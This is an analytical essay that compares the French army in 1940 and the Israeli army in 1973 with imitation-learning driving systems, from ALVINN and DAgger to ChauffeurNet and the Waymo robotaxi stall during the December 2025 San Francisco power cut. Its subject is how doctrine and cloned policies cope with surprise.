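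France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, along its border with Germany. The high command therefore expected a German attack to go around it, through the plains of central Belgium. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) traces the successive versions of Gamelin's plan. In September 1939 Gamelin intended to advance to the Escaut River in Belgium. In November he moved the planned line 65 to 95 kilometers farther east, to the Dyle. In March 1940 he added the Breda variant, which sent the French Seventh Army all the way into the Netherlands. An earlier version had held much of that army in reserve near Reims, behind the center of the front.

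Gamelin wanted to fight away from French industry, keep Britain committed and add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to the Allied side. The force for Belgium grew from 15 divisions to 30 and included the best mechanized units (Robinson, *Time for a Rethink?*, 2024). General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the northeastern front, objected that the Germans might make their main effort in the center, where the reserve would no longer be available. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Dutch was out of the question.

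For months, Gamelin's assumption about the Germans was right, as their first plans put the main effort through Belgium. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of those plans came down in Belgium, which seemed to confirm what the Allies expected. Hitler then dropped the plan as too predictable and adopted General Erich von Manstein's idea of sending most of the armor through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills farther south, and crossing the river Meuse near the town of Sedan. This outside change came from an opponent and hit the French plan where it was weakest.

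French commanders thought the hills and the river would make the area much easier to defend, so they saved their better troops for elsewhere. Ng writes that three of the army's worst "series B" divisions were where the main German attack came. These divisions consisted mostly of older reservists and were the last to receive equipment.

### Why the tank counts differ

Counts of French tanks in 1940 range from about 1,000 to about 4,500, largely because they answer different questions.

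| What is counted | French | German | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks built by June 1940 | 4,500 | – | Ng |
| All tanks in the army | 4,100 | 2,500 | Ng |
| Tanks on the front facing Germany | 3,254 | 2,500 | Ng |
| Tanks available for combat in the west | 2,431 | 2,439 | Doughty |
| Tanks in armored and mechanized divisions | 1,000 | 2,500 | Ng |

Doughty got the French total by adding the 146 armored combat vehicles listed in Gamelin's memoirs to the 2,285 battle tanks listed in a 1947 French article. The German total comes from the memoirs of the tank general Heinz Guderian and excludes command vehicles. Ng's figure for the French front, based on later research, is about 800 higher than Doughty's. The two may have classified tanks, other armored vehicles and obsolete models differently.

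In every row except the last, France had about as many tanks as Germany or more. The last row shows how differently the two armies used them. Germany put its tanks into ten armored divisions, while France had three armored and three mechanized divisions and spread the rest of its tanks among the infantry.

The Allies also had more troops. Shuster counts 151 Allied divisions against 135 German ones, and Ng about four million Allied soldiers against three million. But 36 French divisions were on the Maginot Line, facing about 19 German ones. The two sides had similar numbers of combat planes, but France was saving planes for a long war, so it met the first attack by about 2,500 German aircraft with some 900 of its own.

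### From the Meuse to the Channel

On May 10 Germany invaded the Low Countries, and the Allied armies moved forward as planned. French troops reached Belgium and found that nobody had built the fortifications they expected. Even so, their mechanized divisions fought well in a large tank battle at Hannut, where they inflicted about as much damage as they took.

Farther south, German armor reached the Meuse on May 12. The next day, after hours of bombing, German assault infantry and engineers crossed the river at Sedan. Two series B divisions, the 55th and the 71st, broke. A local French counterattack began only on the morning of May 14, after German tanks had crossed.

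Bigger counterattacks went no better. France's armored divisions were meant to support infantry and had no reconnaissance units of their own. Their units arrived separately at several railheads and kept running short of fuel. Few of their tanks had radios, and tank commanders also had to fire the gun. Ng describes how heavy tanks of the 3rd Armored Division left the Sedan area to relieve a fort on the Maginot Line while German tanks were about to break out some ten miles to the north.

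Orders were slow at the top too. Gamelin's headquarters was far from the front and had no radio. Neither Gamelin nor Georges had a complete staff, so officers traveled between their two headquarters every day.

On May 15 Gamelin told Édouard Daladier, the war minister, that German tanks had broken through. Daladier demanded an immediate counterattack, as in 1918. Gamelin answered that he had no reserves for one. German tanks reached the Channel on May 20 and cut off the Allied armies in the north. Weygand, who had replaced Gamelin by then, later estimated that France lost at least three-quarters of its most modern equipment in the north.

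### What warnings the army had

French commanders had two kinds of signs that conditions had changed. Some indicated that tanks and aircraft had sped up war, and others that the attack might come through the Ardennes.

| Date | Signal | What the French command did |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | In a map exercise run by General Gaston Prételat, German forces came through the Ardennes and reached the Meuse in about 60 hours | Gamelin thought the exercise assumed the worst, and the sector stayed weak |
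| September 1939 | German armor and aircraft overran Poland | The operations bureau saw no need to change tactics, though the army formed its first armored division in October |
| Spring 1940 | Intelligence collected many clues pointing to the Ardennes. Around May 1 the military attaché in Bern passed on a warning that named Sedan as the main axis | Nobody combined the clues into an estimate of German intentions, and the plan stayed the same |
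| May 10–12, 1940 | Troops and air crews reported armored columns in the Ardennes | The best Allied forces continued into Belgium |

France had eight months to react to the Polish campaign, but Doughty's account shows how officers could discount this evidence. Many thought the terrain on their own frontier was unsuitable for large armored units, and they cited the Spanish Civil War against those who praised mechanized warfare. Their objections had some merit, because Poland's army and landscape did differ from France's, and one campaign couldn't show which differences mattered.

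The clues from spring 1940 are harder to judge, because we now know which ones were correct. Shuster takes the claim that French intelligence had many such clues from the historian Ernest May's book *Strange Victory*. The plans captured in January were genuine, and they had pointed to Belgium. French intelligence also concentrated on how many divisions Germany had and neglected how Germany meant to use them. Gamelin later complained that he had been poorly informed about the Ardennes.

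Keeping the Seventh Army near Reims would have been useful wherever the Germans broke through, so a commander didn't need to predict the Ardennes attack to prepare for it. Early in the war, Gamelin had mentioned a possible attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes and had told Georges to keep large reserves, but neither point shaped the final plan. By May, the army had spent months working out detailed timetables for the move into Belgium, and even a commander who wanted to change the plan would have found it difficult.

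### The new tactics of June

In June 1940, the army under Weygand held a deep belt of strongpoints instead of a continuous front. The strongpoints were often villages and could defend themselves on every side. German tanks might pass between them, but they would take fire, and their infantry and supplies would have trouble following. The French also used their 75 mm field guns against tanks.

When the Germans attacked on June 5, the strongpoints hurt them. Robinson reports that one armored corps lost 80 of the 500 armored vehicles in its first wave that day. So the French army, despite its reputation for rigidity, had changed its defensive tactics within four weeks of the German invasion.

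By then 60 French and four British divisions faced 142 German ones. The strongpoints could slow a breakthrough, but stopping one required mobile reserves, and the army had lost its best mobile units in the north. Corps commanders also struggled to coordinate their divisions, which left many of them fighting alone. The Germans committed most of their reserves and broke through. France signed an armistice on June 22.

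### Was the doctrine to blame?

In 1974 Doughty argued that France lost in 1940 because it failed to mass its tanks, and he traced that failure to the lessons of 1918 and the politics of the citizen army. Shuster argues that the critical mistake was Gamelin's plan, which prepared for only one German course of action, and that poor doctrine only worsened an already hopeless position. Robinson defends the tactics and argues that the battle of Gembloux proved they could work.

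At Gembloux, in central Belgium, two German armored divisions attacked the French First Army on May 14 and 15. Their corps commander didn't wait for two more infantry divisions on the way, and French artillery broke the assault. Robinson quotes the historian Jeffery Gunsburg, who calls this a legitimate test of whether the French army could withstand such an attack. Robinson thinks Sedan wasn't a legitimate test, because the defenders there were among the weakest French troops.

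Robinson is right about Sedan, but Gembloux is evidence only that French tactics worked under conditions close to those that had produced methodical battle. The Germans attacked where the French expected them, and the French had good troops and artillery ready to fire. The battle didn't test how the doctrine would work once German tanks were behind the front and headquarters had only hours to respond.

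The armored counterattacks near Sedan come closer to such a test, and they went badly. The tanks were good, but the divisions couldn't move or coordinate fast enough. This is the best evidence for Doughty's side, although the divisions also struggled because they were new and short of fuel and radios.

The most damaging decision of the campaign broke French doctrine, as Robinson shows by quoting two historians, Don Alexander and Larchet. Doctrine called for keeping a strategic reserve until the enemy's main effort was clear, but Gamelin sent it to the Netherlands in advance. The view that France lost by obeying its own manuals too closely cannot explain this decision.

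The past did influence the plan in another way. Shuster notes that the Allies expected an attack through Belgium partly because the Germans had succeeded there in 1914. They could have looked instead to the previous war, in 1870, when Prussia and its allies captured a French army at Sedan. But Gamelin also wanted Belgian and Dutch divisions and British goodwill, and those motives had little to do with copying an earlier war.

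The plan and the doctrine explain different parts of the defeat. The plan put weak troops in front of the strongest German force, with too few reserves behind them. Doctrine, and the organization that followed from it, made the available units slow to recover. The relative importance of the two depends on what the Seventh Army could have done if it had been at Reims. Robinson thinks France would probably have had the strength to seal the gap and strike back. The Seventh Army's light mechanized division supports this view, since a division of the same type held its own at Hannut. But the army's orders would have come from the same headquarters, by telephone and courier, so it too might have reacted slowly.

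The comparison with a cloned policy therefore holds for only part of this case. Methodical battle resembled such a policy because it reproduced what had worked in 1918, did well under similar conditions at Gembloux and couldn't keep up at Sedan. But the army also had officers who knew why the rules existed and could imagine situations where they wouldn't apply. Georges described the danger in the center before it happened, and Gamelin had the authority to keep the reserve where it was.

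## The Israeli army in October 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. Within two days Israel had lost at least half of the tanks it had stationed on the Egyptian front, and on October 8 its first large counterattack there failed. By the end of the month, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army of at least 30,000 men. Israeli soldiers changed their methods in those weeks, but reserves also arrived and Egypt made a serious mistake, so it is hard to say how much the new methods contributed.

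### What worked in 1967

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. It captured the Golan Heights on the Syrian border and the Sinai, the desert between Israel and the Suez Canal. Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* attributes the victory to intelligence, aircraft and tanks. Israeli officers knew when Egypt's air defenses would be least ready, and pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian planes on the ground. After breaking through in the east, tanks drove across the Sinai with little or no infantry.

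The army then reorganized around these successes. It converted some infantry brigades into tank brigades and left the remaining mechanized infantry, who rode in armored carriers, to mop up after the tanks. It also neglected artillery because it expected aircraft to do the same job. By 1973 the air force received more than half the defense budget.

In 1967, however, Israel had controlled the skies, and its tanks had advanced against poorly prepared troops. That campaign couldn't show whether tanks would succeed on their own without those advantages.

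### The assumption that Egypt would wait

Israeli Military Intelligence had a separate theory about when war would come, which became known as "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not start a major war until it had an air force that could challenge Israel's and missiles or bombers that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. Senior officers thought Egypt was still a couple of years away from having such weapons.

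Eliyahu Ze'ira, the director of Military Intelligence, also promised 48 hours' warning of any attack. Every war plan depended on this promise. During those two days, the air force would destroy the Arab air defenses and reservists would travel to the front.

The conception was a theory of how an opponent reasoned, so it doesn't fit the model of copying past decisions. It had also been fairly good. In January 1972 Egypt's war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued that Egypt needed a stronger air force and a better-trained army before it could fight, and most senior Egyptian commanders opposed going to war soon. But President Anwar Sadat wanted to fight a smaller war sooner, and he dismissed Sadiq that October. For another year, Israeli intelligence kept predicting the decisions Sadiq would have made.

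### How Egypt planned around Israeli doctrine

Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic stalemate, and Egypt needed only a strip of land on the canal's east bank to do it. In 1971 he told his generals that even ten centimeters of the Sinai would help. These limited aims let Egypt avoid the kind of war Israel was good at.

Egyptian planners kept the first phase of the attack within 12 to 15 kilometers of the canal, where a dense system of anti-aircraft missiles and guns could protect the troops and the Egyptian air force could mostly avoid fighting Israeli pilots. The infantry crossed first, with large numbers of rocket launchers and Sagger anti-tank missiles. A Sagger has a range of about a mile, and its operator steers it by wire until it hits. Israeli tank units had too little infantry and artillery to suppress the missile crews, so the Egyptians planned to dig in and wait for the tanks to attack.

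Israel had built a high sand wall along the canal, and its planners thought Egypt would need at least 24 hours to breach it and establish a sizable bridgehead. Egyptian engineers bought powerful water pumps and used them to wash many openings through the wall in two to three hours.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Israeli leaders saw many novelty signals before the attack, and they acted on some of them.

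| Signal | Who saw it | Why it changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian engineers used water cannons in exercises | Israeli planners | They apparently didn't realize how much time the pumps would save |
| From September 26, Syria canceled leave, called up reservists and moved nearly its whole army into attack positions | David Elazar, chief of the General Staff, and senior officers | Intelligence said Syria would not fight alone. At most, they expected revenge for 12 fighters that Israel had shot down on September 13 |
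| Egypt had unusually many troops and radio messages near the canal | Military Intelligence | Egypt had announced its annual maneuvers |
| On October 4 and 5, the Soviet Union evacuated its officials' families from Egypt and Syria | Elazar, Ze'ira and senior commanders | Nobody could explain it. Ze'ira wavered, then fell back on the conception |
| At about 4:30 a.m. on October 6, a trusted source reported an attack planned for 6 p.m. | Prime Minister Golda Meir, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan and Elazar | They mobilized the reserves, but the attack began at 2:05 p.m. |

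A false alarm had made the conception more convincing. In May 1973 Arab forces had made similar preparations. Military Intelligence considered war very unlikely, but the government called up some reservists at great expense. No war came. In October, few commanders wanted to challenge the analysts who had been right in May.

The victory of 1967 had also reduced Israel's warning time. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) points out that Israel didn't realize that occupying the canal's east bank had deprived it of advance notice. Egyptian troops could now prepare an attack about 200 meters from Israeli positions, under cover of an exercise.

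Elazar took precautions without rejecting the conception. He put the armed forces on their highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan, which had 177 by noon on October 6. Gawrych thinks these reinforcements saved the Golan from capture. In the Sinai, General Shmuel Gonen, the head of Southern Command, ordered the tanks to move into their final positions at 4 p.m. The Israelis expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it began at 2 p.m.

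### The counterattack of October 8

Israel had about 290 tanks in the Sinai when the war began. Many crews rushed toward the canal to help the small garrisons in the Bar-Lev Line, a chain of forts along its bank, and drove into missile ambushes. The CIA estimates that about half the tanks were out of action within 36 hours, while Gawrych reports that only about 100 remained by the end of the next morning. Pilots had expected to attack the air defenses first but had to support the ground troops instead. Israel lost 30 planes on the two fronts in the first 27 hours.

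Elazar saw from these losses that the enemy had changed. On the evening of October 7 he approved only a limited attack. A reserve division under General Avraham Adan would drive south, parallel to the canal, staying at least three kilometers from it to avoid the worst of the anti-tank fire. The division was not to approach the forts, and it could cross the canal only with Elazar's permission.

Other reports made the situation look better than it was. The air force believed it had knocked out seven Egyptian bridges, but several were dummies and engineers quickly repaired the real ones. Intelligence officers estimated that Egypt had 400 tanks on the east bank, about half the true number.

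Shortly after midnight, Gonen changed the plan. He wanted Adan to approach the forts and prepare to cross the canal. Adan had 183 tanks but only four artillery guns, and the promised air support didn't come because most of the aircraft were needed over the Golan. One brigade took the wrong road south and ended up facing the Egyptian position head-on instead of from the side. At 10:05 a.m. Southern Command reported that the Egyptian army was about to collapse. Elazar, who was in a cabinet meeting, approved a crossing through an assistant without speaking to Gonen.

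At about 11 a.m. a battalion of some 25 tanks charged and lost 18 within minutes. At 1:30 p.m. another battalion of 25 charged in the same area and also lost 18, and the Egyptians captured its commander. Adan's division had about 100 working tanks left that evening. Adan later wrote that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine". The next day another division commander, Ariel Sharon, attacked in defiance of Elazar's orders, lost about 50 tanks and gained no ground.

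Earlier warning might not have prevented these defeats. Murray (2014), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, argues that the surprise lay less in the timing of the attack than in how well the Arab armies fought. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) draws on an account by Jackie Even, Sharon's deputy, to argue that the failed counterattacks did far more harm than the intelligence failure.

The events of October 8 mostly support this view, because two reserve divisions had reached the front by then and the tanks still charged without enough support. But the battle wasn't a clean test of the doctrine. Adan had asked to wait for the remaining reserves, and two days' warning would have brought more of them to the front. Gonen also overruled a plan that took the missiles into account.

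### New tactics, reserves and an Egyptian mistake

The CIA describes how tank crews soon found ways to counter the Sagger missile. One tank in each formation watched for launches and warned the others, which often gave them time to take cover. Crews also fired at the launch point to distract the operator, who had to keep steering the missile. Firing at places where missile crews might be hiding worked too but wasted ammunition. The best method was the old one of sending tanks and infantry forward together, with the infantry fighting the missile crews while the tanks fought enemy tanks.

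The blind charges stopped after a few days. The army had no formal system for spreading lessons during a war. General Meir Finkel, who later ran its doctrine department, dates its first such system to shortly before the 2006 Lebanon war. Marcus (2014), in a review of Finkel's book *On Flexibility*, reports that Finkel credits an informal culture in which commanders on the ground improvised and units acted on their own initiative. The army also ran some training centrally. When American TOW anti-tank missiles arrived, it opened a course for instructors on October 11, and troops had the missiles ready for battle on October 14.

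But new tactics against the Sagger can't be the main reason for the recovery. The CIA found that enemy tanks had hit at least 75 percent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. That figure covers both fronts and all three weeks, so missiles may have done more of the damage in the Sinai at first. Anti-aircraft missiles worked mainly by disrupting Israeli air attacks, and Israel lost fewer planes per flight than in 1967.

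Reserves mattered more. By October 9 Israel had sent about 700 tanks to the Sinai, though only 300 were in working order. The mobilization was untidy, but it delivered more combat power in less time than the plans required. Standard procedures let crew members who had never served together share a tank without performing worse. Israel could therefore lose a battle on October 8 and attack again a week later, whereas France in 1940 had already committed its strategic reserve.

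Israel had that week because Sadat refused to advance farther after Egypt's crossing. Israel used the pause to push back the Syrians and repair tanks, but its recovery was still far from certain. *October 12, 1973* (Matania and Seri-Levy, 2024) describes strategic confusion among Israel's defense leaders that day, once they understood that they might not be able to defeat the Egyptian army.

Sadat ordered an advance toward the mountain passes of the Sinai to relieve the pressure on Syria. The Egyptian chief of staff and both field army commanders objected because the tanks would leave the protection of the anti-aircraft missiles. The attack went ahead on October 14 and returned the war to conditions that suited Israeli doctrine. Egyptian tanks drove across open ground toward Israeli troops in defensive positions, and Egypt lost between 200 and 280 tanks in a day. That night Elazar told Meir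 that "we are back to ourselves" and that the Egyptians were too.

On the night of October 15, Israeli forces began to cross the canal. Planners assumed the Egyptians would again fight as they had in 1967, so they allowed one day for the crossing and another to reach Suez City and encircle Egypt's Third Army. One brigade lost 56 of its 97 tanks in the first 12 hours. A small force got across, but Israel couldn't send any more tanks over for 37 hours because Egyptian troops still blocked the roads to the crossing. Doctrine had expected aircraft to clear the way for tanks. Instead, once the tanks were over in strength, they destroyed anti-aircraft missile sites, which let the air force support them again.

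Israel completed the encirclement about a week later than planned. More than 2,800 Israelis died in the war, compared with 983 in 1967.

Israeli crews changed their behavior within days, without waiting for new doctrine, and returned to a method the army had neglected. A cloned policy could not have recovered this way. But the generals learned more slowly than their crews and were still using the 1967 timetable for the crossing.

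### Preparing to recover instead of predicting

In *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011) argues that armies rely too heavily on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield, which generally doesn't work, and that they should instead prepare to recover from surprise. The book examines seven cases and grades each recovery on a scale that runs from failing even to limit the damage to overcoming the surprise and devising a new response.

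*AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise* (Finkel, 2020) names four elements of flexibility. Israel had them to very different degrees in 1973.

| Element | What it requires | Israel in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual and doctrinal | Junior officers can challenge doctrine, and doctrine gives a balanced view of all forms of war | Doctrine strongly favored tanks |
| Organizational and technological | Units combine different arms and have several ways to do important tasks | Tank units had little infantry or artillery and depended on aircraft |
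| Command and cognitive | Commanders adapt quickly, and juniors take the initiative | Strong in small units, uneven among generals |
| Learning during war | The army collects lessons and circulates them fast | Mostly informal |

Israel was strong in only part of one element, yet it recovered. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because Finkel considers doctrinal flexibility essential for developing flexible command. One possible explanation is that Israeli officers were used to improvising even though their doctrine was narrow. If so, an army's habits of argument and initiative may matter more than the balance of its doctrine.

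Commanders' initiative also did harm in this war. Gonen turned a cautious plan into a reckless one, and Sharon repeated the mistake the next day. Commanders who are free to depart from orders can return to old habits as easily as invent new tactics.

France in 1940, one of the book's examples of failure, also suggests that flexibility helps an army only if it survives long enough to use it. France adopted new tactics only after it had lost its best mobile units. In 1973 the width of the Sinai, the reserves and Sadat's pause gave Israel enough time. On the Golan, where Israel had much less room to retreat, it depended on the tanks that Elazar had sent because of incomplete warnings. Finkel is right that an army shouldn't rely on 48 hours' notice for its defense, but acting on doubtful warnings can give it time to recover.

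The Israeli army later adopted many of these ideas. Finkel describes exercises, held yearly since 2014, that confronted the chief of staff with surprises like that of 1973. Yet Hamas surprised the army on October 7, 2023. The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, had counted on intelligence to give warning, and had dismissed Hamas's plan for a mass assault as unrealistic. A paper from IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes an intelligence sergeant who warned shortly before the attack that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Matania (2025), in *October 7th*, proposes that the air force prepare for various surprise attacks that could keep it from using its full strength for several hours, not only for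 a repeat of October 7.

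## Cars that learned from human drivers

Experiments since about 1990 have shown that driving policies trained to copy humans can fail in several ways, even with no opponent. Driverless taxis on real streets also rely on designed rules and human helpers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the helpers couldn't keep up.

### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, from 1989, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of from a human driver. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN* that real images from enough different conditions would have been hard to collect. The label for each image was the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. After training, the van followed a 400-meter path through woods in sunny fall weather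 at half a meter per second.

Pomerleau wanted to train the network on a person's driving next, but foresaw that recordings of a good driver wouldn't show it how to recover after drifting off course.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau altered camera images to teach a network to steer a van back on course after it strayed. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, software made 14 extra versions of each image, shifted by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, to simulate the view from a van that was off course. A simple geometric model adjusted the driver's recorded steering to suit each version. After about five minutes of training, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road not used in training.

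A long straight road caused a different problem, because the network lost its ability to handle bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 images. Each new image replaced an old one with similar steering, so images of straight road couldn't crowd out images of bends.

Shifted images are easy to label because the correct steering follows from geometry. If the van is a meter too far to the right, it should steer left, and nobody needs to ask the driver. But this method can't determine what the driver would do about a cyclist who wobbles into the lane.

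### Asking the driver afterward

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets the missing answers from the human. It works in rounds:

1. A person drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and engineers record every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The person labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add the labeled situations to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

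*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* tested DAgger in a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain behavior cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were very similar and contained few examples of how to recover from the policy's mistakes. DAgger's kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

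A second test used the game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often left Mario pressed against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in, and couldn't free him. DAgger collected those positions, and the policy learned to escape from them.

Step 2 is riskier on a road than in a game, where a fall does no harm, because it lets a half-trained policy drive into dangerous situations. Like other remedies for drift, DAgger doesn't by itself prepare a policy for outside changes such as snow.

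### Learning from the wrong cue

Pomerleau once trained ALVINN's neural network to steer a van along a dirt road with a ditch on the right. The van drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when it drove the other way. The road looked much like the ground around it, so the network had relied mainly on the ditch, which was now on the left.

*Causal confusion* occurs when a policy learns what accompanies an action instead of what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very accurately from the light. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to use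 the view of the road, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. Networks given this action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the added input made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing the game.

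Wang and colleagues tested two driving networks in the simulated city of Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one received the car's recent path as input. That network predicted recorded driving better but drove only about half as far. It averaged 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 interventions and 3.4 collisions for the other network. Collisions varied widely between runs, so their exact ratio is uncertain.

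To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then tested different subsets to see which performed best. In two simple tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough. Asking the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions also helped in those tasks, but not in the video games. They had not yet tried the method on realistic driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the narrower problem of a policy that repeats its own previous action, and its method needs no trial runs during training.

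The Israeli army made a similar mistake by relying on tanks after 1967, but its officers, unlike a cloned network, could have asked whether tanks would succeed without control of the air.

### Why a stopped car stays stopped

In recorded driving, a car that is stopped at one moment is nearly always still stopped at the next, because it is waiting at a red light or behind another car. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input can learn to apply no throttle whenever the speed is zero. If the car then stops for any reason, it may never start again.

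*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inertia problem and measures it in a simulator. The policies copied a program with full knowledge of the simulated world rather than human drivers. All the demonstrations came from one town, in four kinds of weather. The table compares how policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of demonstrations drove on streets without traffic.

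| Result | Trained on 10 hours | Trained on 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, familiar town and weather | 97% | 96% |
| Trips completed, new town and weather | 91% | 55% |
| Trips that ran out of time, new town and weather | 4% | 42% |
| Traffic lights crossed on red, familiar town and weather | 47% | 27% |
| Traffic lights crossed on red, new town and weather | 64% | 78% |

Training on ten times as much data made the policy better in the town where it was trained, where it ran fewer red lights, but much worse in the new town and weather. Codevilla and colleagues found that as the data grew, a larger share of failures came from cars standing still. The additional hours all came from the same town, so they strengthened the policy's tendency to stay stopped without adding much variety.

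More data sometimes helped. In the new town with familiar weather, the 100-hour policy completed 72 percent of trips, compared with 66 percent for the 10-hour policy. The networks in the table had trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs before they learned to drive. Networks without this pretraining did best with 100 hours of driving data, but still did worse than pretrained networks did with less.

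As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive. This pushed it to rely more on visible evidence, such as a clear road or a green light, and less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, the change raised the share of completed trips from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

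### ChauffeurNet's synthetic mistakes

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tried imitation with far more data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving on real roads. Other software turned the sensor data into a map seen from above, with other road users drawn as boxes. The network used this map to plan the car's path for the next two seconds.

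With plain cloning, the policy still got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it. Bansal and colleagues therefore added mistakes to the data. They took a recorded path, moved the car by up to half a meter and turned it by up to 60 degrees at the midpoint, then drew a smooth path back. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which the expert had never done, so the team added penalties to discourage the network from doing either. In a random half of the examples, training used only penalties like these and ignored how closely the network matched the expert.

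A network given the car's recent motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. To guard against this causal confusion, the researchers also hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

The researchers tested several versions of the model in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-center on a curve, the plain cloning model never recovered. Adding only the synthetic mistakes let it recover in the half of cases where the car was moving more slowly, and the final model recovered every time. The final model hit a parked car in 10 percent of cases, while every other version did so about half the time. It was less reliable behind a slow car, and twice it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

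Plain cloning nevertheless predicted ordinary recorded driving more accurately than the final model, so a company that tested only on recordings would have chosen the model that drove worse.

The final model drove a real car through turns and stop signs, although Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional path-planning software. It no longer learned only by imitation, because its designers also penalized collisions directly during training. But they could add only the mistakes they thought of to the training data, and only on streets like those in the recordings.

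### When several actions are right

More recent work addresses a different weakness of copying. If half the drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, a network that minimizes its average squared error will steer between the two, straight at the far curb. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a driving command. Different starting numbers can lead to a left or right turn, so the policy doesn't have to average them.

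Diffusion models can drive unreliably, so Machado and Antonelo also trained theirs to predict the expert's action directly. They removed this second output before using the policy to drive. In a simple test with several correct answers, the error was about 10 percent lower than with diffusion alone and 85 percent lower than with ordinary cloning. In a simulated town, the policy also learned to complete its routes without infractions sooner than one trained with diffusion alone. Machado and Antonelo still list drift as a limit of behavior cloning.

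### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there.

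The cars had a rule to treat intersections with dark signals as four-way stops. In unclear situations, a car could also send a request to remote staff, who would advise it without taking control. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some blocked traffic while they waited.

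The cars coped for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service shortly before 6 p.m. It told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The failure came in the handover from cars to people, which was set up to handle only rare, separate surprises. It was not a failure of pure imitation, because engineers had designed the rule for dark signals, and that rule suited the situation.

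An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a procedure can fail. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a normal day brings 5 a minute. If the requests are independent of each other, the chance of more than 20 in a given minute is less than one in ten million. But a blackout makes them arrive together. If 25 requests arrive each minute and staff still answer 20, the queue grows by 5 every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes.

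Tesla's robotaxis in the city each had a human driver on board to help. Elon Musk said the outage did not affect them.

French units in 1940 also lost time waiting for a distant headquarters. But soldiers can act without orders, as Israeli tank crews did in 1973, and some decide to do so sooner than others. Cars with the same software, however, tend to register low confidence at the same time.

Experts first suspected that the blackout had disrupted mobile phone networks and cut the cars off from remote staff. A Waymo spokesperson also mentioned poor local connectivity at the time. In its fuller account, the company blamed the backlog, though both problems may have contributed.

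### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo announced that it would send its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures with the city and update its training for police, fire and ambulance crews. The company explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It had kept them after those conditions changed, as armies sometimes keep an old doctrine.

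The cars now receive information about outages, which lets them abstain less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the staff used to correct a car's choice.

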